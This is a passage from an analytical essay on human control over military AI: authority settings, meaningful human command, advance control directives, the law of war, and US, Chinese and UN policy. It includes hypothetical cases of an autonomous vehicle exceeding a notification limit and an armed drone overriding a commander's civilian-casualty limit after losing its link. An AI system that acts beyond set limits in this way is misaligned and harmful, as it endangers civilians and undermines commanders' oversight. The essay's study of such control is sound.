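The group also built on six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish explain these dimensions and stress that each is a matter of degree. The dimensions fit the air-defence case well.

| Dimension | 02:00, officer must approve | 02:11, missiles, officer may veto | 02:21, plane, officer may veto |
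| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom of choice | Fire, wait or investigate | Allow or block the shot | Allow or block the shot |
| Ability to change what the system does | Nothing fires without the officer | Veto, or restore approval | Veto, or restore approval |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Ten seconds | Ten seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | Good | Good, because a raid is obvious | Poor |
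| Understanding of the system | Good | Good, because the switch has just happened | Poor if the officer has forgotten the setting |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Good | Good, because this is what it was built for | Poor |

The authority level doesn't change between the second moment and the third. The officer has the same veto and the same ten seconds, but three of the six dimensions get much worse. A log that recorded only authority levels would not show this. Control can therefore weaken while the level stays constant, so a scheme that adjusts the level has to monitor these dimensions too.

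The six dimensions have no minimum levels, so they can show that the officer had less control at 02:21 than at 02:11, but not whether the control at 02:11 was enough. They therefore work better as a checklist for designers and investigators than as a legal standard. Boardman and McNeish do describe failed control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy, has too little time, understanding or power to affect the result, and may still take the blame for it. Diplomats have begun to call this nominal human control, and our duty officer is a good example of it.

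They also accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, for example in missile defence. People may then be able to exercise control only beforehand, and for that control to be meaningful, they have to think through the moral and legal contingencies. At an airbase, one fairly obvious contingency is a friendly plane with a dead radio.

### Does anyone have to be watching?

Wood goes further and argues that a system can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can supervise or recall it once it is running. Wood still writes that arguably every system should be under meaningful control, and denies only that this control has to be live.

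The argument compares weapons to ordinary machines such as thermostats. Someone who sets a thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day without watching it. In this view, people who launch weapons can control them in a similar way if they understand them and limit where, when and against what they work. For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night when no bulldozers are out. If the weapon then does what the commander meant it to do, Wood calls it "will-extending" and regards the commander as the author of the result. Requiring live control over each attack would also forbid missile defences that hardly anyone objects to, which is why Wood describes some versions of meaningful human control as a ban in disguise.

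The same reasoning leads Wood to reject tracking. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition visits an office that is too cold for them. The thermostat can't respond to the colleague's condition, but its owner still controls it and has forgotten to turn it up. International law doesn't require weapons to respond to moral reasons. People have to do that, and if they do it badly, they are still in control but have used that control negligently, like someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air.

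By this argument, if the commander who approved the 15-minute hold knew that the software sometimes mistakes slow aircraft for cruise missiles, and accepted the risk, then the shot at the plane was under human control and that commander must answer for it. This usefully stops people from using "the system was autonomous" as an excuse. But Wood also requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. If nobody had thought about aircraft arriving after a raid, the shot extended no one's will, and even by this more permissive standard the cell had lost control. The thermostat is also too simple a comparison for an adaptive scheme, because its owner chose the temperature that morning, whereas in the cell the software changed the setting and nobody on duty chose anything.

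Against the general argument, Amoroso and Tamburrini held in earlier work that limits on place and time can't guarantee control, because the conditions that justified a launch may not last. The Israeli Harpy can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time a mobile radar can move next to a school. Even if the decision to launch was sound, the weapon could then attack in a situation that nobody assessed. The 15-minute hold has the same flaw on a smaller scale.

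The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Wood also wants tight limits on area and duration and rules out weapons that learn in the field, while Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a salvo at a specified line of tanks. They disagree mainly about how long a human decision remains valid and who must show that it still is. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid whatever states haven't agreed to allow. Wood would rely on competent commanders and assumes throughout that they act in good faith, arguing that no rule would matter to those who don't. But rules also exist for well-meaning people who are tired, rushed or on the telephone. A setting that expires when the threat ends is safer for them than one that somebody must remember to cancel.

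Wood is much more critical of decision support, arguing that people tend to defer to a machine that gives its recommendation first, and that a person who merely defers has stopped acting as a moral agent. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading" and thinks they can be a greater hazard than autonomous weapons. If so, moving the cell back from veto to approval could reduce human control, since the officer would go from accepting a commander's considered plan to rubber-stamping a label. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel only partly support this view, since participants were often reluctant to follow an algorithm. Wood concedes that design and training matter, so offloading seems to depend more on how people use a system than on which kind it is.

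Amoroso and colleagues see the same danger in decision support but propose instead to improve the conditions in which people give approval. For the cell, that would mean restoring approval at 02:13 and giving the officer more than the word "missile" to base the decision on, such as the contact's speed, the night's flight schedule and a direct line to the tower.

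## Can commanders keep control by setting the terms in advance?

Better information for the duty officer helps only if that officer's approval is a good place to exercise control. Annett and Giordano argue in a Breaking Defense essay that approval comes too late, because by the time someone is asked to approve a strike, software may already have limited the options by positioning forces and prioritising targets. Suppose a staff could deal with the rocket launchers near the village in 160 ways, and software discards half of the remaining options at each of four steps: where to search, which site to rank first, which unit to use and which munition to load. The commander sees ten options and never learns what the other 150 were.

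Having a human approve all four steps would fix this, but the software would lose much of the speed that makes it attractive. SYNTHComm therefore builds the commander's preferences into the software beforehand. Annett and Giordano expect this guidance to be more detailed and precise the less people intervene later.

The diagnosis seems right, but it supports adding early guidance more than it supports dropping the late check, which can still catch something nobody foresaw, such as a school bus. A month earlier, Annett and Giordano had themselves written that when a system acts within pre-set constraints, human influence is "reduced at the moment it matters most".

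Other critics of last-minute approval give different reasons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which raises human certification as an alternative to human control, argues that it hardly seems meaningful for a person 4,000 miles away to release a weapon. Distance is probably the wrong measure, because a distant officer with a live image can know more than a nearby one who sees only a label. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes a stronger case by following decisions through a weapon's whole life. Developers choose the training data and design the screen, commanders choose where and when to use the weapon, and operators guide, watch and stop it. In some ways operators have the least control of the three, so a commander's limits on a mission can provide more control than a last-minute intervention.

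### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues base their alternative, "meaningful human command", on mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and the limits and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it. In the alternative, the subordinate can be a machine. The commander sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine acts within them without constant supervision. Hepworth and colleagues argue that supervision depends on a link the enemy can jam, and that it slows down systems that armed forces buy for their speed. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

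Hepworth and colleagues present this as a successor to meaningful human control, which they define narrowly, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre, and also Wood, accept some control exercised in advance, so part of the proposal already counts as meaningful control under their definitions. The bigger change is how much the machine may work out for itself, which Hepworth and colleagues illustrate with a fictional story.

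An exploding drone hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle and tells it, in ordinary speech, to get the soldier to surgical care. The vehicle's software offers three routes:

- a fast one over open ground, with the highest risk of detection
- a partly covered track with a moderate risk, where debris may block the way
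- a well-hidden one with a low risk, which is slow and steep and could drain the vehicle's energy

The commander picks the second and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then repeats the mission, route and main constraints back to the commander.

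On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, and the vehicle reports the delay. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that keeps the vehicle concealed adds 7%. It sends a message, which fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. The software takes the detour anyway. Partway through, the commander receives the news and sends approval, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

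On a one-hour drive, the limit would be three minutes and the detour would add about four, so the breach is small. But the order requires the vehicle to notify the commander without specifying whether it must wait for an answer, or what it should do if none comes. It's also unclear whether the limit applies to each detour or to the total delay. On a literal reading, three detours of 4% each could add 12% without triggering a message.

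Taking the detour was still sensible. The soldier was stable, waiting could have been fatal, and the vehicle kept to the concealment limit, which protected the rest of the unit. The same reasoning would be alarming in an armed drone. Suppose a commander allows a strike on the launchers if it is expected to kill no more than two civilians. The drone's software estimates four deaths, and then the link fails. The software treats destroying the launchers as the real purpose and fires, two minutes before the commander's approval arrives. A machine that has lost contact may reasonably relax a limit on its own delay, but not one that protects other people.

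The story doesn't escape Annett and Giordano's complaint either. The commander chose among three routes, but the software chose the three.

### Which principles can a machine meet?

Hepworth and colleagues also revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of mission command for machines, which was more doubtful. AUSA, the US Army association that published Bunker's paper, quotes his view that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

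| Principle | What it involves | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | Each side has confidence in the other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem in the same way | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Acting for the purpose when no new orders come | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Working out how to do what the order requires | Yes and no | Yes |
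| Disciplined initiative | Acting independently within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and acting despite them | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six answers have moved to a full yes. Hepworth and colleagues cite both recent advances in AI and the story, but the story is weak support because its writers decided that the machine would follow the intent. The answer on orders is the most secure, since route planners already turn a destination into a route. The answer on understanding is the least secure because, according to the same chapter, researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, and the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

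### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, asks whether people can authorise a machine's actions in advance rather than in real time. Real-time supervision is difficult when cyber defences act faster than anyone can follow, or when a swarm does too many things at once. An undersea drone may also cruise for so long without incident that its supervisor stops paying attention. Devitt proposes rehearsing these operations in simulation at a human pace, by slowing down the cyberattack and speeding up the voyage. The commander works through the decisions with lawyers, technical specialists and experienced operators, then signs the result as an advance control directive.

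The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may perform. It would set out the legal framework, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and the safety procedures. It would also cover what to do with a damaged machine and which records to keep for later review.

The model for setting terms in advance is the advance care directive, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding before they became unable to decide. A directive carries less weight if the patient had missing or misleading information, or had only one conversation with experts instead of sustained discussion. A commander's signature would likewise carry little weight if nobody had explained where the software tends to fail.

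Devitt warns that ample evidence shows medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every combination of events. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine won't deviate from what was agreed. The second point is weaker than the first. If a directive overlooks something, a doctor may notice that it doesn't fit the case, but a machine that never deviates will keep following it.

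The analogy is also weak because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while commanders accept risks to villagers who haven't agreed to them. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal blame and lasting moral distress. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't replace the villagers' consent.

Devitt means something different by human command than Hepworth and colleagues do. In Devitt's account, the commander authorises a set of actions and the conditions for each, and expects to list many more options than they would in an order to a person. In Hepworth and colleagues' account, the commander states a purpose and some bounds, and the machine works out how to achieve that purpose. The machine can also divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines.

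In Devitt's story, the vehicle improvises at the fallen tree. Under a directive, it could take the detour only if the directive covered a blocked track and a dead link. Otherwise it would follow its default, which might be to stop and wait with the soldier on board. An investigator can check a directive more easily because the authorised actions are written down, but a vehicle acting on intent can handle surprises better. Intent seems the better basis for evacuations, where waiting can kill and a detour harms nobody else, while a directive seems better for strikes.

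### Intent in a form a machine can use

Commander's intent is useful largely because it is short. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes mission command as a deliberate imbalance in which detailed data flow up from the field and concise intent flows down. According to the article, this works because everyone from squad leaders to senior officers shares an ethos and a tactical framework. A sergeant who hears "get him to surgery, stay hidden, don't waste time" knows not to force a family's car off the road. If the commander has to write down everything the sergeant already knows, the order will be as long as a manual and still have gaps.

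Defence in Depth's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* raised this worry in 2015, predicting that autonomous tactical AI would limit commanders' ability to manage how their intent is interpreted and carried out. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* warns that an AI that can't interpret a superior's intent would cause a "total breakdown" of the system. It adds that the AI must be able to explain its own intent to the people and machines around it.

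The reply is that recent AI systems accept instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has to write the manual. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes dozens of AI agents that run in a home basement and hunt for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols reports that the agents can work from a commander's intent, though learning how to state that intent took some failures. This is weak evidence about war, since a misunderstanding in this hobby wastes only a few hundred dollars. Still, it suggests that stating an intent is becoming easier than finding out how the system interpreted it.

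A commander would learn more by asking the vehicle about something the order leaves out, such as "What will you do if the track is blocked and you can't reach me?", than by having it repeat the order, which it could do without understanding it. That question would have exposed the missing rule before the vehicle left.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Soldiers sometimes hold fire when their orders and the law would both let them shoot, for instance at a teenage conscript washing in a river. A directive can require such mercy only where its writers thought of it, so even a machine that understood its orders perfectly might still shoot. But soldiers also break rules out of fear or revenge, and a machine that reliably kept to its limits would not. People who care mainly about the number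 of wrongful deaths could reasonably accept that trade if the machine were that reliable.

### When the directive is out of date

Devitt quotes the Prussian general Moltke's warning that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond first contact with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Just Security similarly argues that commanders rarely know fully how an autonomous weapon will perform or how its surroundings may change, and that no testing can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts.

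Wood gives the best reply, which is that commanders should choose situations in which little can change. Some limits on a weapon are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Other limits are settings, such as an instruction to shut down an hour after launch. Wood also expects precautions to become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow.

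The length of the time limit matters because civilians may enter the target area after launch. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle enters the area. The chance that at least one has entered is about 10% after ten minutes and 45% after an hour. A commander who checked the road carefully at launch would have good grounds to rely on that check for the first ten minutes, but much weaker grounds after an hour.

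Devitt's system would also compare what its sensors detect with the baseline data in the directive. Designers could make it stop when the two differ too much. This check would detect a bus on a road that should be empty, but not that a barracks became a refugee shelter last week, because the building looks the same from above.

### Trust in one direction

Delegation between people depends on mutual trust. SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, explains that subordinates must trust their superiors to have done the analysis and issued clear orders, and superiors must trust subordinates to act in good faith, within the spirit of the order as well as its wording. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't return trust, but think one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and people continue to oversee it.

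That is plausible for the evacuation, because the vehicle doesn't require reassurance or hide bad news to protect a career, as a human subordinate might. But trust also lets a subordinate tell a superior that an order rests on a mistake. Designers could partly replace this function of trust by having the software report any fact that contradicts the stated reason for an order. For example, if the commander wants the launchers destroyed because they are about to fire, but their crews have left, the software should report that.

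The commander's confidence must also rest on the right reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers start to treat it like a loyal dog, but a quirk in its training makes it favour a familiar beacon.

An AI agent's success on hard tasks can also mislead commanders about how it will do on easy ones. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders therefore can't assume that an agent that can do a hard job can also do an easier one, as they usually can with a sergeant. Nichols would judge agents by their record on each kind of task, much as armed forces certify people for particular tasks.

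### Who answers for the result?

If designers, commanders and operators each set some of the terms, each can blame the others. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that authority becomes diffuse when it moves to earlier stages, which makes it less clear who is responsible for an outcome. In a later essay, they propose extending responsibility to the architecture that produces the decisions. That is reasonable as long as named people answer for the architecture, because software cannot be tried or punished.

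Suppose the wounded soldier had died during the detour. The designer wrote the failsafe that relaxed the limit. The commander chose the vehicle, set the limit and approved the detour when it was half over. That approval shouldn't shift much responsibility to the commander, because by then the commander could only continue or reverse what the vehicle had already begun.

Nichols offers the simplest rule, that commanders must own every authority and every risk because answerability doesn't pass to a machine. According to a summary of his article in JNSLP, a national security law journal, Major Matthew Miller also starts from command responsibility and uses it to define meaningful human control in both design and use. Making commanders answer for everything is clear and gives them a strong reason to ask questions, but it is unfair to a commander who had no way of learning about the failsafe.

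Devitt's directive handles this better by separating functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised. The commander is responsible for the failsafe if the directive described it and the commander signed, but the manufacturer is responsible if it left the failsafe out. Devitt compares this with Australian proposals for self-driving cars, under which the company is liable while the software drives and the human is liable after taking over. But Devitt insists that in war, responsibility must still trace back to specific people.

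Some failures come from a combination of terms that were each reasonable, as at the airbase. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should understand the directive for every system in the force and accept ultimate responsibility. With 40 kinds of system and 50 pages for each, the commander would have to understand 2,000 pages. Devitt therefore expects senior leaders to rely on summaries, so whoever writes the summaries also influences what the commander knowingly accepts.

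### The limits that delegation needs

The replies to these objections mostly depend on firm limits, which must be firmer for an armed machine than for an evacuation vehicle. The table gives invented examples of such limits for the evacuation vehicle and for a drone sent to attack the launchers near the village.

| Limit | Evacuation vehicle | Armed drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Until it reaches the hospital | 20 minutes, then it can no longer fire |
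| Area | The chosen route and nearby detours | One stretch of road outside the village |
| Target type | None, because it is unarmed | Launchers that an analyst has identified |
| Recall | The commander can redirect it | The commander can cancel the attack at any time before release |
| Lost link | Continue, and relax the delay limit if necessary | Return without firing |
| Changed facts | Report and adapt | Hold fire if anyone else enters the area |

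Wood doesn't think control depends on recall, but requiring it for the drone seems wise, because commanders can usually attack the launchers later but can't undo a villager's death. Recall fails if the link is lost, so the time limit has to run on the drone's own clock.

A ship's missile defence would instead need to remain free to fire if it lost its link to commanders, so preset limits on target speed and operating time would have to protect any airliner nearby.

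Short limits also have a drawback. If the launchers stay hidden for 25 minutes, the drone returns without attacking them, and the rockets may hit the town. The commander can renew the order for another 20 minutes, but should have to look at a new image of the road first.

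## What do the law of war and national policies demand?

The binding rules are general, and no treaty requires a drone's permission to fire to expire after 20 minutes, or a commander to look at a new image before renewing it. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined it, but many of its rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, which grows out of states' consistent practice.

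The Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take its main precautions. That plausibly covers more people than the one who gives the final approval. At the village, the planner who matched a munition to the vehicles also has legal duties, as does a commander who sets the rules for later strikes, but the software has none. These duties apply equally whatever tools the attackers use, whether decision support or autonomous weapons.

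These rules also leave room for authority to vary. Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify a target, which states generally take to mean whatever is practicable at the time, given military and humanitarian considerations. Ten minutes of checking is feasible for a parked truck but not for a missile seconds from impact. Better software can make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare every target record with last week's images overnight, a headquarters that has the program will struggle to justify not running it.

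The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and it has a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. It sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough, so a 90% confidence cut-off in targeting software is an interpretation of the law. An officer with a specific reason for doubt can't dismiss that doubt because the software gives a score of 91%.

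The duty to cancel is harder to reconcile with a veto setting. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With an approval setting, the officer who approves the attack is an obvious person to notice this. But if the weapon fires unless someone objects, and the only person who could object is distracted, nobody can notice. The Protocol doesn't specify whether attackers must have someone watching, but its requirement of constant care for civilians suggests that they should, at least where civilians may be present and watching is possible.

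### The reasonable commander

The law has no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have decided. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this as asking what a trained and competent commander would do under similar conditions, judging in good faith on what was known at the time. The American officers who reviewed the *Vincennes* shootdown reasoned similarly when they called the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him.

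That case also shows a weakness of the test. Bad information can excuse the person who decides, and AI can supply bad information that looks convincing. The duty to verify partly addresses this, since a commander who never opened the file can't use misinformation as an excuse. But a commander who opens it and finds only a label and a score may be unable to tell that they are wrong.

Under the reasonable-commander standard, a competent commander would want to know how well the software performs on the kind of case at hand. Relying on an image classifier could be reasonable in clear weather, but it would not be in snow if soldiers know that snow ruins its accuracy. A commander would probably also fail the standard by striking without looking into the software's warning that a school is beside the target, if the software is usually right about schools. The standard has no built-in preference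 for human opinion over software, because the commander needs good grounds for trusting either.

With a veto setting, somebody has to judge proportionality in advance for every attack the setting would permit. This is fairly easy for missiles over open sea, where civilian harm would come mostly from debris, but close to impossible at the village, where proportionality depends on who is standing near the truck.

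### When proportionality becomes a number

Dorsey mainly warns that decision support may reduce proportionality to a calculation. Software can estimate the civilian deaths from a strike, but someone still has to compare them with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Dorsey thinks AI continues an older trend, and the best example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths that several armed forces have used in targeting. If the estimate is below the cutoff, officers may be able to authorise the strike without asking higher command.

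The cutoff is therefore a form of adjustable authority that predates the current software. It uses a casualty estimate to determine who may approve a strike. This is sensible as a rule for assigning decisions, since more dangerous strikes should go to more senior people, but it becomes a problem when officers treat it as the legal test. Suppose the cutoff is five. A strike expected to kill one civilian can still be unlawful if the target is a single empty lorry, and a strike expected to kill six may be lawful if it stops rockets that are about to hit a town. The cutoff would send only the second strike to a more senior officer.

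A single average can also hide a small chance of many deaths, which a commander needs to know about. Suppose the road by the launchers is empty nine times in ten, but one time in ten a bus with 40 people is passing. The average is four deaths, which is under the cutoff, so a more junior officer may approve a strike with a 10% chance of killing 40 people. When software produces the estimate, its output in effect determines who approves the strike, and an undercount of one or two deaths can move the decision down the chain of command. It would be safer to choose the approver based on the high end of the range of possible deaths.

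Dorsey identifies automation bias, anchoring, and loss of skill among commanders who keep following recommendations as psychological risks. Anchoring means a commander's judgement stays close to the first number on the screen even after new facts arrive. The loss of skill would also weaken commanders' reviews of past strikes and the precautions they take in later ones.

These fears are reasonable, but Dorsey supports them with general research on bias rather than measurements of commanders using casualty estimates. The experiments on Israeli personnel are a partial counterexample, because high estimates of collateral damage made participants more reluctant to follow the algorithm. Dorsey also overstates the limits of software by writing that its data processing allows for no uncertainty, since a program can show a range or the chance of a bus. Investigators can also check a written estimate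 afterwards, which they can't do with a commander's intuition. The risk seems to come mostly from showing one number and attaching a permission to it.

### Does the lawyer review the setting?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before using it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but it does legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules.

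An autonomous drone clearly needs a legal review, but it is less clear whether targeting software that only makes recommendations does. Although the software isn't a weapon, an army that relies on it to choose a thousand targets a day has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. The argument against requiring a review is that almost everything a headquarters buys affects its attacks somehow, and lawyers can't review all of it.

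A UN definition of autonomous weapons from September 2026 may have moved this boundary. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That wording would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording refers to weapons and components "operating together". In a network where any sensor may feed any launcher, this could include a program that is merely able to help find targets for an autonomous weapon. Such a program might then need a legal review. The chair of the talks maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, so states may never apply it so broadly.

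Adjustable authority also poses a problem because someone can change a system's behaviour without buying anything new. Suppose lawyers reviewed the airbase's veto setting when it stayed on for two minutes after a raid, and a technician later extended this to 15 minutes. The weapon and software are the same, but the setting is now much more likely to still be on when a transport plane appears. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), offers a workable test: states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. The change to 15 minutes would meet that test if "modification" includes a changed setting.

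Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, go further and call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. For an adjustable system, this would be practical only if lawyers approved a range of settings in advance. For example, they could approve any hold from zero to three minutes and require a new review for anything longer.

### American policy

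The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (3000.09) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment." It sets no minimum level, so it permits adjustable authority, but some of its other provisions restrict how designers may adjust that authority.

Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the forces receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no autonomous mode. A strike drone with a switchable autonomous mode therefore needs the review, even if its commanders intend to approve every target. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The airbase system qualifies because its intended targets are missiles.

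The directive also prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to choose its own targets when it loses contact with its operator. This rules out one of the riskier triggers for adaptive authority, in which the AI gains power whenever an enemy jams the link. Designers must also give operators clear feedback about the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off, which the duty officer at the airbase lacked.

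None of this applies to decision-support systems, because the directive covers only weapons. If Maven proposes a target and an officer selects it, the missile that hits it counts as semi-autonomous, no matter how little the officer examined the proposal. The directive is also an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

DiNapoli wants to close this gap by making meaningful human control the Pentagon's standard for using AI in targeting, including target development, which current rules largely don't address. Various measures at different stages could provide that control, so a person wouldn't have to approve every shot. DiNapoli argues that the department already applies such a standard in effect, though disjointedly.

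Current practice offers some support for that. In 2021 the colonel in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop against small drones. A 2024 White House framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. But that same year the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Rules of engagement can change from one campaign to the next, so current practice is a weaker safeguard than a standing policy would be. If DiNapoli is right that the department already meets the standard, adopting it would add little burden, so if officials expect a heavy burden, that suggests the department doesn't already meet it.

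### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

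American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a right to "any lawful use" includes them. The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government should decide how its military uses AI, because it answers to voters for how it fights. It said a supplier that can forbid uses in the middle of a war has a kind of veto over military policy. Anthropic answered that a company needn't sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither determines how much a human should decide in a given attack.

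The disputed line also fits adjustable systems badly. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to rank targets, and an officer must approve each one. The commander then changes the setting so that the system fires unless someone objects. The model does the same work as before. An officer is still nominally supervising, so the commander could argue that the weapon isn't "fully" autonomous, and the company might never learn of the change. The exceptions did not restrict decision support, which falls below that line, and Maven used Anthropic's Claude for it.

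A supplier's limit also lasts only as long as the customer needs that supplier. The Pentagon's decision to replace Claude in Maven suggests that the supplier's restriction will affect military practice less than the department's own rules.

### China's promise and its purchases

The Chinese military's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, consistently holds that machines may sort data, draft options and save time, but a human commander decides and bears the responsibility. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and narrowed them to about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human final authority over operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

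Articles that linked AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of this rise comes from the newspaper writing more about the subject. Lim searched for phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", and nobody sorted the articles by hand. The count therefore measures how often the newspaper uses these phrases and can't establish what officers believe. Still, nothing appears in this newspaper without official approval, so the repetition indicates a settled public position.

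That position permits adjustable authority. The articles describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene, and they use the same terms as American officials: "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The position also covers decision support more directly than the Pentagon's directive does, because its subject is AI in command. But it is doctrine published in a newspaper, and it sets no time limits, requires no checks and includes no review that an outsider could examine.

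Meanwhile, the Chinese military is buying AI tools. According to Lim, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul examined thousands of procurement requests for a study in *Foreign Affairs*. They found prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support, and suggested that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

The purchases are compatible with the doctrine, because a program can propose a plan and leave a commander to approve it. Maven fits the American promise that humans make the final decision in the same way. The danger is that the commander may not be able to judge the plan. Xi Jinping's purges have left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled, and neither remaining member has commanded troops in the field. If experienced officers are also scarce lower down, more commanders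 will have the authority to approve plans that they can't judge well.

Lim adds that the purges may corrupt the software's data, because officers who have watched superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate. If a brigade with 100 launchers reports that 90 are ready when only 60 are, a planning program will build its attack around 30 launchers that don't work, without indicating any uncertainty. A veteran might have known to discount the report. Lim acknowledges that software that relies on radar or satellite images is less exposed to this problem. Lim found no articles on AI and data quality that connected false reporting under political pressure to the data that military AI would use.

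The link to Xi's motives is more speculative, because procurement requests show only what an army wants to buy, and many armies with experienced officers want the same things.

### The UN draft

The most detailed international text is a December 2025 draft by a consensus-based expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons within the law. It lists five measures that states should take. The right-hand column applies these measures to the airbase.

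| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it could mean at the airbase |
| --- | --- |
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | A named commander assesses the veto setting before anyone can use it |
| Effects that those responsible can anticipate and control, for example through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Only missiles, for a few minutes, within a set radius, and no more than six shots |
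| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Possibly no automatic switch from approval to veto |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | The officer can stop the system at once |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | No firing in the corridor where transport planes land |

The limit on the number of engagements would have been the most useful that night. Restricting the system to missiles didn't help, because the software had classified the plane as a missile. A limit of six shots for six missiles would have made the system require human approval before firing a seventh.

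The third measure matters most for adaptive schemes. If an authority level is a "mission parameter", the software may not raise its own authority unless a human steps in, so only adaptable schemes are acceptable. A designer could reply that the commander approved the switching rule beforehand, so the software is applying the parameters, not changing them. The draft doesn't settle this. The stricter reading protects an officer who misses the notice of a change, but it would require somebody to press a button at the start of every raid.

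The draft also includes proposals for states to provide understandable displays, train operators and reduce automation bias. These issues affect decision support too, but the draft is about autonomous weapons, so an army could ignore the proposals when it buys a program that only recommends targets.

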